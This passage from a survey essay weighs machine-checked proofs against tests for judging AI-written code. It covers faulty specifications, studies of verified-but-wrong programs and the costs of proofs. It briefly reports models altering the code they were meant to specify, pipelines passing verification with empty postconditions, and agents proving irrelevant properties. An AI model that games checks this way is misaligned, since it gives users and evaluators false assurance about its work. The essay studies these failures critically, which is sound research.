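| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications when it also wrote the programs, but it finished only 63% of the projects. If each specification had an independent 87.3% chance of being proved, the agent would almost never finish a project with 60 of them, since 0.873^60 is about 0.0003. The 27 complete projects show that failures cluster. The agent can prove every specification in some projects, while others contain a group of specifications that all depend on an invariant it didn't find. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten unproved specifications.

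Successful agents built up shared lemmas instead of proving each specification from scratch. In the complete solutions, lemmas the agents wrote themselves made up more than 70% of the median proof. The specifications that needed long chains of lemmas were the hardest. In runs where agents had to write both the program and the proofs, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no lemma, but 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

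Letting the agent write the program can make the proof easier. In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm. Such a program is correct by the benchmark's standard, but a user who needs speed may not want it. But writing the program also adds work and another source of errors. Across all agent-project pairs, 17 succeeded only when the program was supplied and 13 only when the agent wrote it.

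The slower agents were often still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit would probably have raised their scores. There were ten projects that no agent solved in either version of the task.

Vero also accepts a proof that the task itself is faulty. An agent can prove that no program meets a specification, that several specifications contradict one another, or that the reference program violates one of them. These proofs exposed several errors that reviewers had missed while building the benchmark. They can't expose a specification that is possible to meet but doesn't match what its author intended.

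## Proofs of the wrong statement

A verifier checks only whether a program meets its formal specification, so if the specification omits a requirement, a wrong program can have a valid proof. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) cites the example of IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers verified in Dafny. IronFleet carries out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When another research team disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

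### Four faulty specifications

The specification of the maximum function in the previous section requires that the result be in the list and that nothing in the list exceed it. Someone could have written this specification badly.

Without an `ensures` line, Dafny has nothing to prove about the result, so a function that always returns 0 passes. Dafny still proves that the function halts and never reads outside the list.

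A postcondition can also be true of every output. This one looks as if it says that m is in the list:

`ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] == m`

The arrow means "implies", but the author should have written "and". When k = −1, the part before the arrow is false, so the whole implication is true for any m.

A third possibility is a postcondition that constrains the result, but too weakly. If it is only `m >= 0`, the verifier would accept a function that always returns 0, even for [5, 3, 7]. It would also reject the correct function, which returns −3 for [−3, −5].

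The last mistake is in the precondition. Suppose the function should work on non-empty lists whose numbers strictly increase, and the author writes:

`requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < |a| ==> a[i] < a[j]`

The precondition should compare i and j with `<`. As written, it includes the case i = j, where it requires a[i] to be less than itself, so no non-empty list can satisfy it. A proof only has to cover allowed inputs, so any postcondition is provable for non-empty lists, even 1 = 2. In a larger program, the verifier would reveal the mistake by rejecting another function's call to this one. A benchmark that verifies functions one at a time may never include such a call.

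A complete specification of sorting must require the output to be in order and to contain each value as often as the input does. If the postcondition only requires order, a function can return an empty list. If it also requires the right length, the function can return a list of zeros. Even if it also requires the same values to appear in both lists, the function can return [1, 1, 3] for [3, 1, 3], when the correct output is [1, 3, 3]. In Dafny, requiring equal counts takes one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, where a is the input and b the output.

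A weak specification is one that some unwanted program also satisfies. Since a computer can't tell which programs are unwanted, Silva and colleagues use a definition that it can check. For each allowed input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition permits. They call a specification

- strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every allowed x;
- weak if A(x) has more than one member for some allowed x;
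- vacuous if there are no allowed inputs;
- infeasible if A(x) is empty for some allowed x, so that no program can meet it.

This measures how tightly a specification restricts the output, not whether it requires the right one. The postcondition m = 0 is strong by this definition, although it is useless for a maximum function. A task with several right answers, such as putting jobs in any workable order, should have a weak specification.

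### How common they are

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed a verifier. Six language models wrote most of them, and two older tools produced the rest. Of these specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, including 1,888 that had no annotations of any kind. In another 840, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe.

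The team then tested each specification on five correct outputs per method and on altered versions of those outputs. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Houdini, one of the older tools, had the worst results, although the verifier accepted its specifications for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark, more than for any language model. Houdini starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. Of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that ruled out every valid input.

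Human-written specifications have gaps too. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) planted faults in 794 real Dafny programs and looked for altered programs that still verified. A manual analysis of some of these found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code.

### Three checks on "verified" programs

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argued that a single verification rate hides three separate questions:

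- Acceptance: does the verifier accept the program?
- Binding: does the program's postcondition refer to the specification, which is in a separate file? At least one `ensures` line must name a function or predicate defined there.
- Fidelity: does the specification capture what the task asked for?

Vempaty and colleagues first examined a pipeline published in 2025 by Yue Chen Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They reproduced the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten samples for each of the 164 HumanEval tasks.

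Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 samples, or 99.1%. Of these, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that did not refer to the separate specification, and 1.9% passed the binding check. On two harder benchmarks, about 90% of accepted samples had no postcondition and 2% to 3% passed the binding check.

The prompt is a likely cause. Its worked example, which the reproduction copied word for word, has a method with no postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements. Dafny checks an `expect` statement when the program runs, but assumes it is true during verification. For most samples, Dafny had therefore proved that the code halts and performs no illegal operations, but not that its answers are right. Only 1,270 of the samples passed the HumanEval+ tests, so at least a fifth of the programs that Dafny accepted failed them.

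Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. The line `ensures r == 2 * x` fully specifies a doubling function, but it fails the binding check because it contains no reference to the other file. A predicate defined as `true` passes. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs. The 94.7% is more informative, because a method without a postcondition has no proven claim about its result, however one judges the other samples.

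On HumanEval, 80.2% of the samples with a postcondition passed the ordinary tests, compared with 94.2% of those without one. The two groups may have contained tasks of different difficulty, so this doesn't show that writing postconditions makes programs worse.

The second pipeline, the team's own, splits the work among seven agents, including separate ones for writing specifications, programs and proofs. It rejects any component that fails the binding check, which the team added after an internal audit found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted did not refer to their specifications.

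| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP tasks in Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Every fully verified program in the table had passed the first two checks, but more than one in ten still failed the tests. The team did not trace the individual failures. A faulty specification is the obvious explanation, but some failures could come from the translation into Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or the tests themselves.

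People who build a pipeline have a reason to choose checks that it passes, and this pipeline passes the binding check by design. But the failure rates are easier to believe because they count against the builders' own system. All the main results come from one model, so other models might leave out postconditions more or less often.

Simple filters can catch the crudest failures. Vempaty and colleagues report that the system described in *AxDafny* (2026), another one for writing verified Dafny programs, checks for missing postconditions, trivially true ones and statements that bypass the proof. Finding a postcondition like `m >= 0` takes other methods, because it is neither missing nor trivial.

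### Running a specification on examples

A postcondition relates an input to an output, so a computer can often evaluate it on a particular pair. Post2Exe, a tool that Xie and colleagues built for VeriContest, turns a Verus postcondition into an ordinary program that returns true or false. The postcondition is too strict if the program returns false for a correct output, and too weak if it returns true for a wrong one, such as 0 for the maximum of [5, 3, 7].

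The VeriContest team produced wrong outputs by planting faults in correct programs and recording the results. If they needed more, they altered correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest, such as those about infinitely many values.

The tool found 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs in a benchmark built with expert review. One was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, where −1 means "not found". It accepted [−9, −8] because it didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0.

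Testing specifications only on valid inputs and correct outputs makes them look much better than they are. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 581 Codeforces problems. Many of the wrong outputs used in the tests came from contestants' hacks. For GPT-5.3-Codex, 76.6% of the specifications accepted every valid input and correct output in the tests, but only 57.8% also rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

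The model could often solve the problems whose specifications it got wrong. It had written a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 such problems for which Agarwal and colleagues had suitable programming results. Writing a correct specification seems to be a separate skill from solving the problem.

Dafny can also test a postcondition without running any code. When a test calls `Max` on [5, 3, 7] and asserts that the result is 7, the verifier can use only the postcondition of `Max` to prove the assertion. If the postcondition is `m >= 0`, the proof fails. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes tests of this kind that exposed postconditions Claude Opus 4.5 had made too weak or left out, even though the method bodies had verified.

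All these methods can miss a fault that none of the examples covers. Their results can also differ from human judgement. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the verified Java specifications, and the main score in Misu and colleagues' study matched the students' ratings on 67. Most of the disagreements came from preconditions that ruled out valid inputs, which the score does not measure directly.

Mutation testing can also score a specification by counting how many altered versions of the program fail verification. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, found that this score agreed well with human judgements of 20 specifications. But a version can fail for reasons unrelated to the postcondition. Misu and colleagues examined the failures for 55 specifications and found that only 27% occurred because the postcondition ruled out the altered behaviour. The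 rest were mostly timeouts and other verification errors.

### Proving that program and specification agree

Ordinary verification proves that the program's output is one that the specification allows. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, add the reverse: any output that the specification allows must be the program's output. If M(x) is the program's output for input x and Q(x, y) says that y meets the postcondition for x, the two claims are

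Q(x, M(x)) and, for every y, Q(x, y) ⇒ y = M(x),

for every allowed x. Take a function that returns the larger of two integers a and b, with the postcondition `max >= a`. For a = 1 and b = 2 the program returns 2, but the postcondition also allows 1. The first claim holds and the second fails.

Many published specifications do not pass. In three earlier collections, Dafny could prove both claims for 76% of the programs (DafnySynthesis), 61% (CloverBench) and 43% (DafnyBench). The other specifications are not necessarily all weak, since a solver may fail to find a proof that exists. DafnyBench was also never meant to have complete specifications.

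Silva and colleagues remove this uncertainty by looking for positive evidence that a specification is weak. They search for a second program that meets the same specification and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. One method in VeriEquivBench calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the second program returns 0.

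Silva and colleagues produced evidence of strength or weakness for 3,910 Dafny methods. Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Those labels are separate from the equivalence proof, which cannot certify a specification like the one for the ladder. To detect contradictory preconditions, the team's tool adds `assert false` and runs Dafny again. If Dafny proves it, the assumptions contradict each other; otherwise the precondition is probably sound, though the solver may have missed a contradiction.

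An equivalence proof can succeed even when the program and the specification agree on the wrong task. For example, a program that returns 0 is equivalent to the postcondition m = 0. On the newly composed problems in VeriEquivBench, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs, at only 2.65%, and Zeng and colleagues found that many of these pairs solved a simplified problem instead of the one in the prompt. The proof also requires a single right output, so a correct specification that allows any workable order of jobs will fail unless someone narrows it to the one order that the program produces.

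### Matching a hidden specification

CLEVER checks both the model's specification and its program against a hidden specification, so writing a weak specification doesn't help the model. The method depends on the hidden specifications being correct, but about half of CLEVER's were faulty.

Requiring equivalence to a reference, even a sound one, rules out other reasonable readings of the English. Claude Code wrote valid specifications for 77 of the 80 problems with sound references in two runs, but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. Sosso and colleagues then asked it to write up to four different readings of each problem it had not yet matched. Of the 290 candidates it produced, 15 matched the reference. An equivalence check can also pass a specification that shares the reference's mistake, because two specifications that no output can satisfy are logically equivalent.

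A more basic objection, from Ye and colleagues, is that a developer who already had a correct specification would not need another. Matching a model's specification against a correct one can therefore measure how well models write specifications in a benchmark, but it can't protect someone who asks for a new program and has no correct specification to compare against.

### Tracing what the proof used

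Proof coverage analysis looks for parts of the code and specification that a proof did not need. Tomb and Joshi (2025) added it to Dafny in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*. Their version labels each statement and condition, and the solver returns the labels it used. If a claim was proved without using the claim itself, the assumptions were contradictory. If the proof did not use a line of code, either the specification doesn't constrain that line or the program never reaches it.

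The first example is a search function specified to return a position strictly between two others. Another function calls it with the positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. The search function cannot meet its specification here, but Dafny assumes it does, and so "proves" that the list [42, 43] contains 45. With coverage analysis on, Dafny warns that the proof used contradictory assumptions.

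Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four collections of Dafny code and got about 700 warnings. Roughly three quarters concerned assumptions or assertions that the proofs didn't need. The most serious problem they found was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny itself generates, which its developers have since fixed. The analysis added little to the median verification time, although the slowest proofs took much longer.

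Coverage shows whether the specification constrains the code, but not whether the constraint is correct. In the earlier example, the function returns 0 and the postcondition is `m >= 0`. The line that sets m to 0 counts as covered because changing the value to −1 would break the proof. Dafny would warn only that the precondition is unnecessary. The solver may also list labels that it didn't strictly need, which hides some gaps.

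### Asking people

Only a person can say what they wanted, so every other method eventually needs someone to read the specification or supply the examples, and even experts miss things. Zeng and colleagues re-examined 50 expert-written specifications from DafnySynthesis. An earlier review had already found that five presented as complete were not, and the equivalence check led to nine more examples with ambiguous specifications or faulty code. Silva and colleagues checked the labels that people had given to 218 specifications and found 20 errors. In 19 of these, the person had labelled a weak specification as strong.

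Most users can't read Dafny, so Zeng and colleagues propose translating the specification back into plain English and asking the user to confirm it. In their experiments, however, Claude took the place of the user. A model is not a safe substitute. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

A concrete example is probably easier to judge than a formula. Someone who can't tell what is missing from `result >= 0` can still see that a ladder with its only rung at 463 needs more than 0 extra rungs. A person could use Silva and colleagues' counterexamples in this way, by deciding whether the second program's answer is acceptable.

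### Whether this is circular

Proofs were supposed to make up for the gaps in tests, but tests are now used to judge whether the specifications are good enough. These tests have the same problems described earlier, as the examples may miss a fault and the expected outputs may be wrong.

Using tests to check a specification is not circular in itself, because the tests and the proof support different claims. The tests are evidence that the specification describes the task, and the proof shows that the program meets the specification on every allowed input. If both claims are true, the program is correct on all those inputs, including untested ones. A program that had only passed the same tests could still fail on other inputs.

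Some faults in specifications are easier to find than faults in programs. If the specification of the maximum function leaves out the requirement that the output be in the list, it accepts an output one above the true maximum for every list, so a single test with such an output exposes the fault.

Other faults are as rare in a specification as in a program. Someone might define a prime as a number n that no whole number from 2 to n − 1 divides. This definition counts 1 as a prime, as did four of Codex's failed programs for HumanEval's prime-number task. A verifier could certify such a program as correct under this definition, but HumanEval's tests would reject it.

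The dependence on tests can also be indirect. VeriContest treats a proof that a known correct program meets a specification as evidence that the specification isn't too strict. It also uses that program to supply the correct outputs for Post2Exe. But it considers the program correct because LeetCode or Codeforces accepted it, and those sites use tests. In the AtCoder audit, one agent's inputs exposed faults in 2.9% of accepted programs. If VeriContest contains such a program, the specification for that problem can pass only if it allows the program's wrong outputs.

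The sites' tests come from outside the benchmark, so this reasoning is not circular. It becomes circular when one model writes the specification, the program and the examples. If the model misreads the task the same way each time, all three agree and every check succeeds. Examples from another source can reveal the misreading, as can a user who looks at a few outputs.

Misu and colleagues tested whether coding agents can learn anything from examples that they can't learn from the verifier. They showed the agents how their specifications scored on one set of examples, then measured the results on another set. On one benchmark, the share of methods for which Codex wrote an adequate verified specification rose from 60% to 75%. For Claude Code it rose from 52% to 62%, but the share of its specifications that passed verification fell from 86% to 74%, because a stronger postcondition is harder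 to prove.

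## Should proofs replace test scores?

The people who most want proofs to take over from tests usually write about software in general, but their reasoning applies to benchmarks too. For a coding benchmark, the argument goes like this:

1. A finite set of tests can't show that a program is correct on every allowed input.
2. A machine-checked proof can.
3. The formal specification captures what the user wants.
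4. Proofs are now cheap enough to require for every task.
5. The share of tasks for which a model delivers a proved program measures its coding ability.

Benchmarks should therefore report that share instead of a pass rate.

Dougherty and Mehta put the idea into practice by turning APPS problems into theorems. Bursuc and colleagues defend it at more length, pointing out that major testing efforts did not prevent the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket or Shellshock, a security flaw that remained in the Bash command shell for 25 years. They expect AI to remove much of the labour that has kept formal verification rare, and can imagine a future in which people write only specifications.

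Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would take AI-generated code with a proof over handcrafted code. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, calls formal verification the only way forward. Hansen counts Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, as an ally, and links to de Moura's February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*

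Even Bursuc and colleagues include unit tests with some of their Lean tasks as an extra check. They hide these tests from the model and run them after the proof has passed.

The claim about finite tests is right for almost every benchmark task, because there are far more possible inputs than tests. The claim about specifications is the weakest of the five, since about half of CLEVER's reference specifications were faulty and a valid proof can be vacuous.

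### What a proof takes for granted

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the best-known objection to program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that a written proof only begins the process by which people come to believe a mathematical theorem. Other mathematicians read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use the theorem in their own work, and people believe the theorem once it has survived this.

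They argued that proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would read them or build on them. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and they saw little reason for the programmer to believe the result. They added that the specifications of real programs are also long and keep changing, and that each change would require a new proof.

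The usual reply is that a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read the proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system kernel, in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly called Coq). The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 67 in the 1979 example. For the xv6 team, one benefit of using agents is that Rocq checks such proofs, so people don't have to inspect them. Kleppmann adds that a proof checker is a small, verified piece of code, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it.

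This answers the objection for the steps of a proof but not for its definitions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that proofs need no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the software and the prover itself do. CompCert, a verified C compiler, and seL4, a verified operating system kernel, went through extensive peer review, and other researchers built verified systems on top of them. This process was much like the social process that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described, but it still left bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, so most of it can't receive nearly as much scrutiny.

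James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that mathematics can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process. In his view, we can prove what would happen on an abstract machine that obeys certain axioms, but only observation can tell us whether a real chip carries out its instructions as those axioms describe. Ten computer scientists, including Susan Gerhart, complained in a letter to the journal that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They accepted Fetzer's distinction but left open how much it matters in practice.

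### Bugs in and around verified systems

Researchers looking for bugs in verified software have mostly found them in the unverified code around the verified parts. In 2011 Yang and colleagues published Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares how different compilers handle them. kirancodes reports in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but found some in its unverified front end.

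In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected each system to the network and the disk. None of them were in the protocols that the proofs covered.

The blog post by kirancodes describes a more recent attempt. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing any compressed data under a gigabyte gives back the original. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent try to break it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which test code on many generated inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105.8 million runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code.

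They did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. It accepts the size listed in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit number starts again from 0 when it reaches 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the runtime allocates only 23 bytes. The program then tries to read up to n bytes into that space. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

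A proof's trusted base is everything assumed to be correct without being proved, such as the verifier, the compiler, the runtime and the model of the machine. In these three cases, the proofs held for the code they covered, and the bugs were in the trusted base, in the specification or in unverified code.

A benchmark that graded Python programs by proof would have an unusually large trusted base, because Python has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, are trying to supply one. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line. Before anyone tries to prove anything about a copy, they run it and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then reviews the work. By November 2026 it had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had covered 16% of CPython.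 A proof about a Python program would still depend on tests, because tests are the evidence that the Lean copy behaves like Python.

A formal model of a program can be badly wrong if no one tests it against the program's code. In an example from *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a research team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the appendix of the research paper on Etcd's algorithm. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

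Proving properties of the compiled program can shrink the trusted base, because nobody then has to trust the compiler or model the programming language. Leip (2026) announced a proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Keles welcomes the approach but notes that the models of the processor and of Linux still have to be correct. The xv6 team found a bug in the RISC-V processor model that its proof relied on, as well as 11 in xv6.

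Fetzer's distinction is therefore a reason to keep tests alongside proofs. A proof covers every allowed input, but only for the layers that someone has modelled, whereas a test runs the whole system, from the compiler's output to the chip, on one input.

### Whether proofs are affordable

Until recently, verification was so laborious that few projects attempted it. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, but Tolmach and Klaus write that verifying it took years of expert work on the specification before any proof mattered.

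AI has considerably reduced the labour of writing proofs. Slides from the project behind Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey verified part of Move, a language for financial contracts, with Claude's help. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies. The saving, roughly three quarters, is uncertain because nobody did the work without AI.

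*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that a language model wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for a compiler. The researchers guided the model but wrote no proofs themselves. An existing 4,200-line proof had taken human experts several months.

The largest project so far comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the small programs through which a fuzzer feeds data to a library.

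The team avoided writing most specifications by turning existing tests into theorems. Suppose an image-decoding library has a fuzz test that passes some bytes to the decoder and exits. OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source projects, runs the test on one input after another and reports any that make it crash. A run that passes shows that the program exited normally on one input. The theorem states that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

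OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. It gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Keles writes of a billion lines, but OpenNET's total fits its other figures better, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million.

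Finding the proofs also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including one in the XML library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It applies to a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. Most PCs and phones use other processors.
- It assumes a single-threaded program that loads no outside libraries while running.
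- It covers only the code that the 239 entry points reach, and EconoTimes notes that the libraries may contain other bugs.
- Anthropic also published specifications for targets that it could not prove, so 239 is a count of successes, not a success rate.

A more serious limit for a coding benchmark is that "does not crash" is a very weak specification. A decoder that ignored its input and always returned a black image would satisfy the theorem, unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the image. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) points out that logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Most of the wrong programs in earlier sections have logic bugs, including the function that returns [8,1,6] instead of [1,6,8], which never crashes.

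The Anthropic project includes two proofs of stronger properties. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, meets the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved in Verus that it behaves like CPython. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Like Andrews and Zhang, the team had to use tests to check its description of Python.

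These results make it reasonable to ask leading models for proofs of function-sized programs. The work of writing specifications is harder to avoid. Tolmach and Klaus write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. This is less of a problem for a benchmark than for most software projects, because its builders write and review each specification only once, and a computer can then check every model's proofs against it. But each model still has to produce the proofs, often over many rounds of error messages, so a proof-based score is a poor substitute for a quick HumanEval run during training.

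### Whether a proved program measures coding ability

A proof-based score combines two abilities. Let p be the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct program, and let r be the chance that it can also prove a correct program correct. If the specifications are sound, wrong programs never count, and the score is

p × r.

Suppose one model writes correct programs for 95% of problems and proves half of them correct, while another writes correct programs for 80% and proves 70% of them. The first scores 47.5% and the second 56%, so the second ranks higher although it writes four times as many wrong programs. Test suites also reject correct programs, but rarely so many. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for nearly every problem but could prove only about one in seven of the correct programs it was given. A missing proof is therefore weak evidence that a program is wrong.

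The value of r also depends heavily on the proof language, since models did far better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean on the same tasks. An excellent human programmer would score zero without knowing the logic needed to write a verifier's annotations, and according to the Dafny post, most software developers have never been exposed to it.

Advocates of proofs have two good replies. One is that r is rising, and has reached about 0.9 for the strongest agents on HumanEval-sized programs with sound specifications. As r approaches 1, p × r approaches p. The other is that proving a program correct exercises a skill that programmers should have. Andrews and Zhang observe that writing a proof about a function forces you to state exactly what it does in every odd case. Their project's 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory, suggest that this is useful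 in practice.

Even with a perfect prover, some requirements would be hard to state. Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, with a clear job that engineers can define mathematically. A user interface is like the seat, which depends on guidelines, customer demands and taste, with no formula. Contest problems and most HumanEval tasks have requirements that can be defined mathematically. Some of FrontierCode's criteria for code that a maintainer would merge are harder to define this way because they concern style. Replacing tests with proofs everywhere would push benchmarks towards the kinds of programming that are easiest to formalise.

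### Luu's experiments with agents

If skill at proof and skill at programming went together, we might expect agents to write better programs when someone told them to use a prover. Dan Luu, in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, tested this in August 2026. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a compression format, in Rust from its official description. Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt, which differed only in an added instruction about how to check the work. They included:

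- provers and other formal tools, such as Lean 4, Verus and ACL2, an older theorem prover;
- testing methods, such as fuzzing, property-based testing and test-driven development, in which the programmer writes each test before the code;
- "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke;
- Default, which added no instruction.

Each version had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, and a run counted as a success only if the program passed every hidden test. Before the experiment, Luu predicted with 52% confidence that formal methods would not do better than the rest.

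The default condition did well above average. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better than formal methods on average, while the results at medium effort were more mixed. Test-driven development did poorly. Luu then examined the agents' work and found that they had used most of the techniques badly, and that those with formal tools had mostly proved irrelevant properties.

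In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu reports a later experiment with that stronger model. Zstd had become too easy, with agents passing every hidden test in over 99% of runs at medium effort, so Luu added two harder tasks. One was IMAP, the protocol that email programs use to read mail on a server, and each version was run 80 times on it. Default again did well, though some versions did slightly better at a higher cost.

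The other was Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. Each version had 25 runs. No version passed all the tests, even after about 14 rounds of work, so Luu compared the share of tests passed. This time, many techniques did better than Default. ACL2 did well, as it had on Zstd, and so did differential testing, which seemed to make agents examine the program's invariants more closely. Test-driven development did poorly again.

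Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the Pandoc results. The runs cost about $90,000 at list prices, but 25 per version is a small sample, and the Default runs may have been unlucky. Trivial changes to a prompt can also change the results greatly, and nobody knows whether the rankings would hold for other programs. Luu estimates that answering these questions would take at least 100 times as many runs.

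Even 80 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. On Zstd, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 77% of runs at the higher effort level. With 80 runs, a rate of 77% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, and a gap of up to about 13 points between two versions could be due to chance. Among 26 versions, a few would probably look unusually good or bad even if all were equally effective.

Luu scored every program with hidden tests, so the experiments also can't show the main advantage of a proof, which is that it can rule out faults on untested inputs. But the August results show that an agent can complete proofs without improving its program. A benchmark that let models choose what to prove would count those proofs as successes.

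### Combining proofs and tests

Some researchers take a middle position, such as using proofs for narrow properties and tests for everything else. Keles thinks people should state which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". The Anthropic project did this for crashes.

A benchmark that followed this approach would publish its usual pass rate alongside the share of programs that a verifier had shown to halt without crashing on every allowed input. For function-sized tasks, the verified share would be close to 100% from the start, since Dafny accepted nearly every HumanEval sample from the pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues reproduced, mostly by verifying basic properties like these. The verified share would be more useful for larger programs in languages like C, where memory errors are common.

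Another position is that benchmarks should run both the tests and the verifier on the same programs and report both results. The two scores give lower and upper bounds on the number of correct programs. Suppose a model submits 100 programs, of which 96 pass the tests and 70 also have proofs. At least 70 programs are correct if the specifications are sound, and at most 96 are correct if the tests reject no correct program. The 26 programs that passed the tests but have no proof are undecided, and better proofs or more tests would narrow the range.

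Disagreements between proofs and tests also reveal mistakes. If a program has a valid proof but fails a test, something must be wrong with the specification, the test or the trusted base. Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline produced 353 such programs on two benchmarks. A single score from either method would have hidden them.

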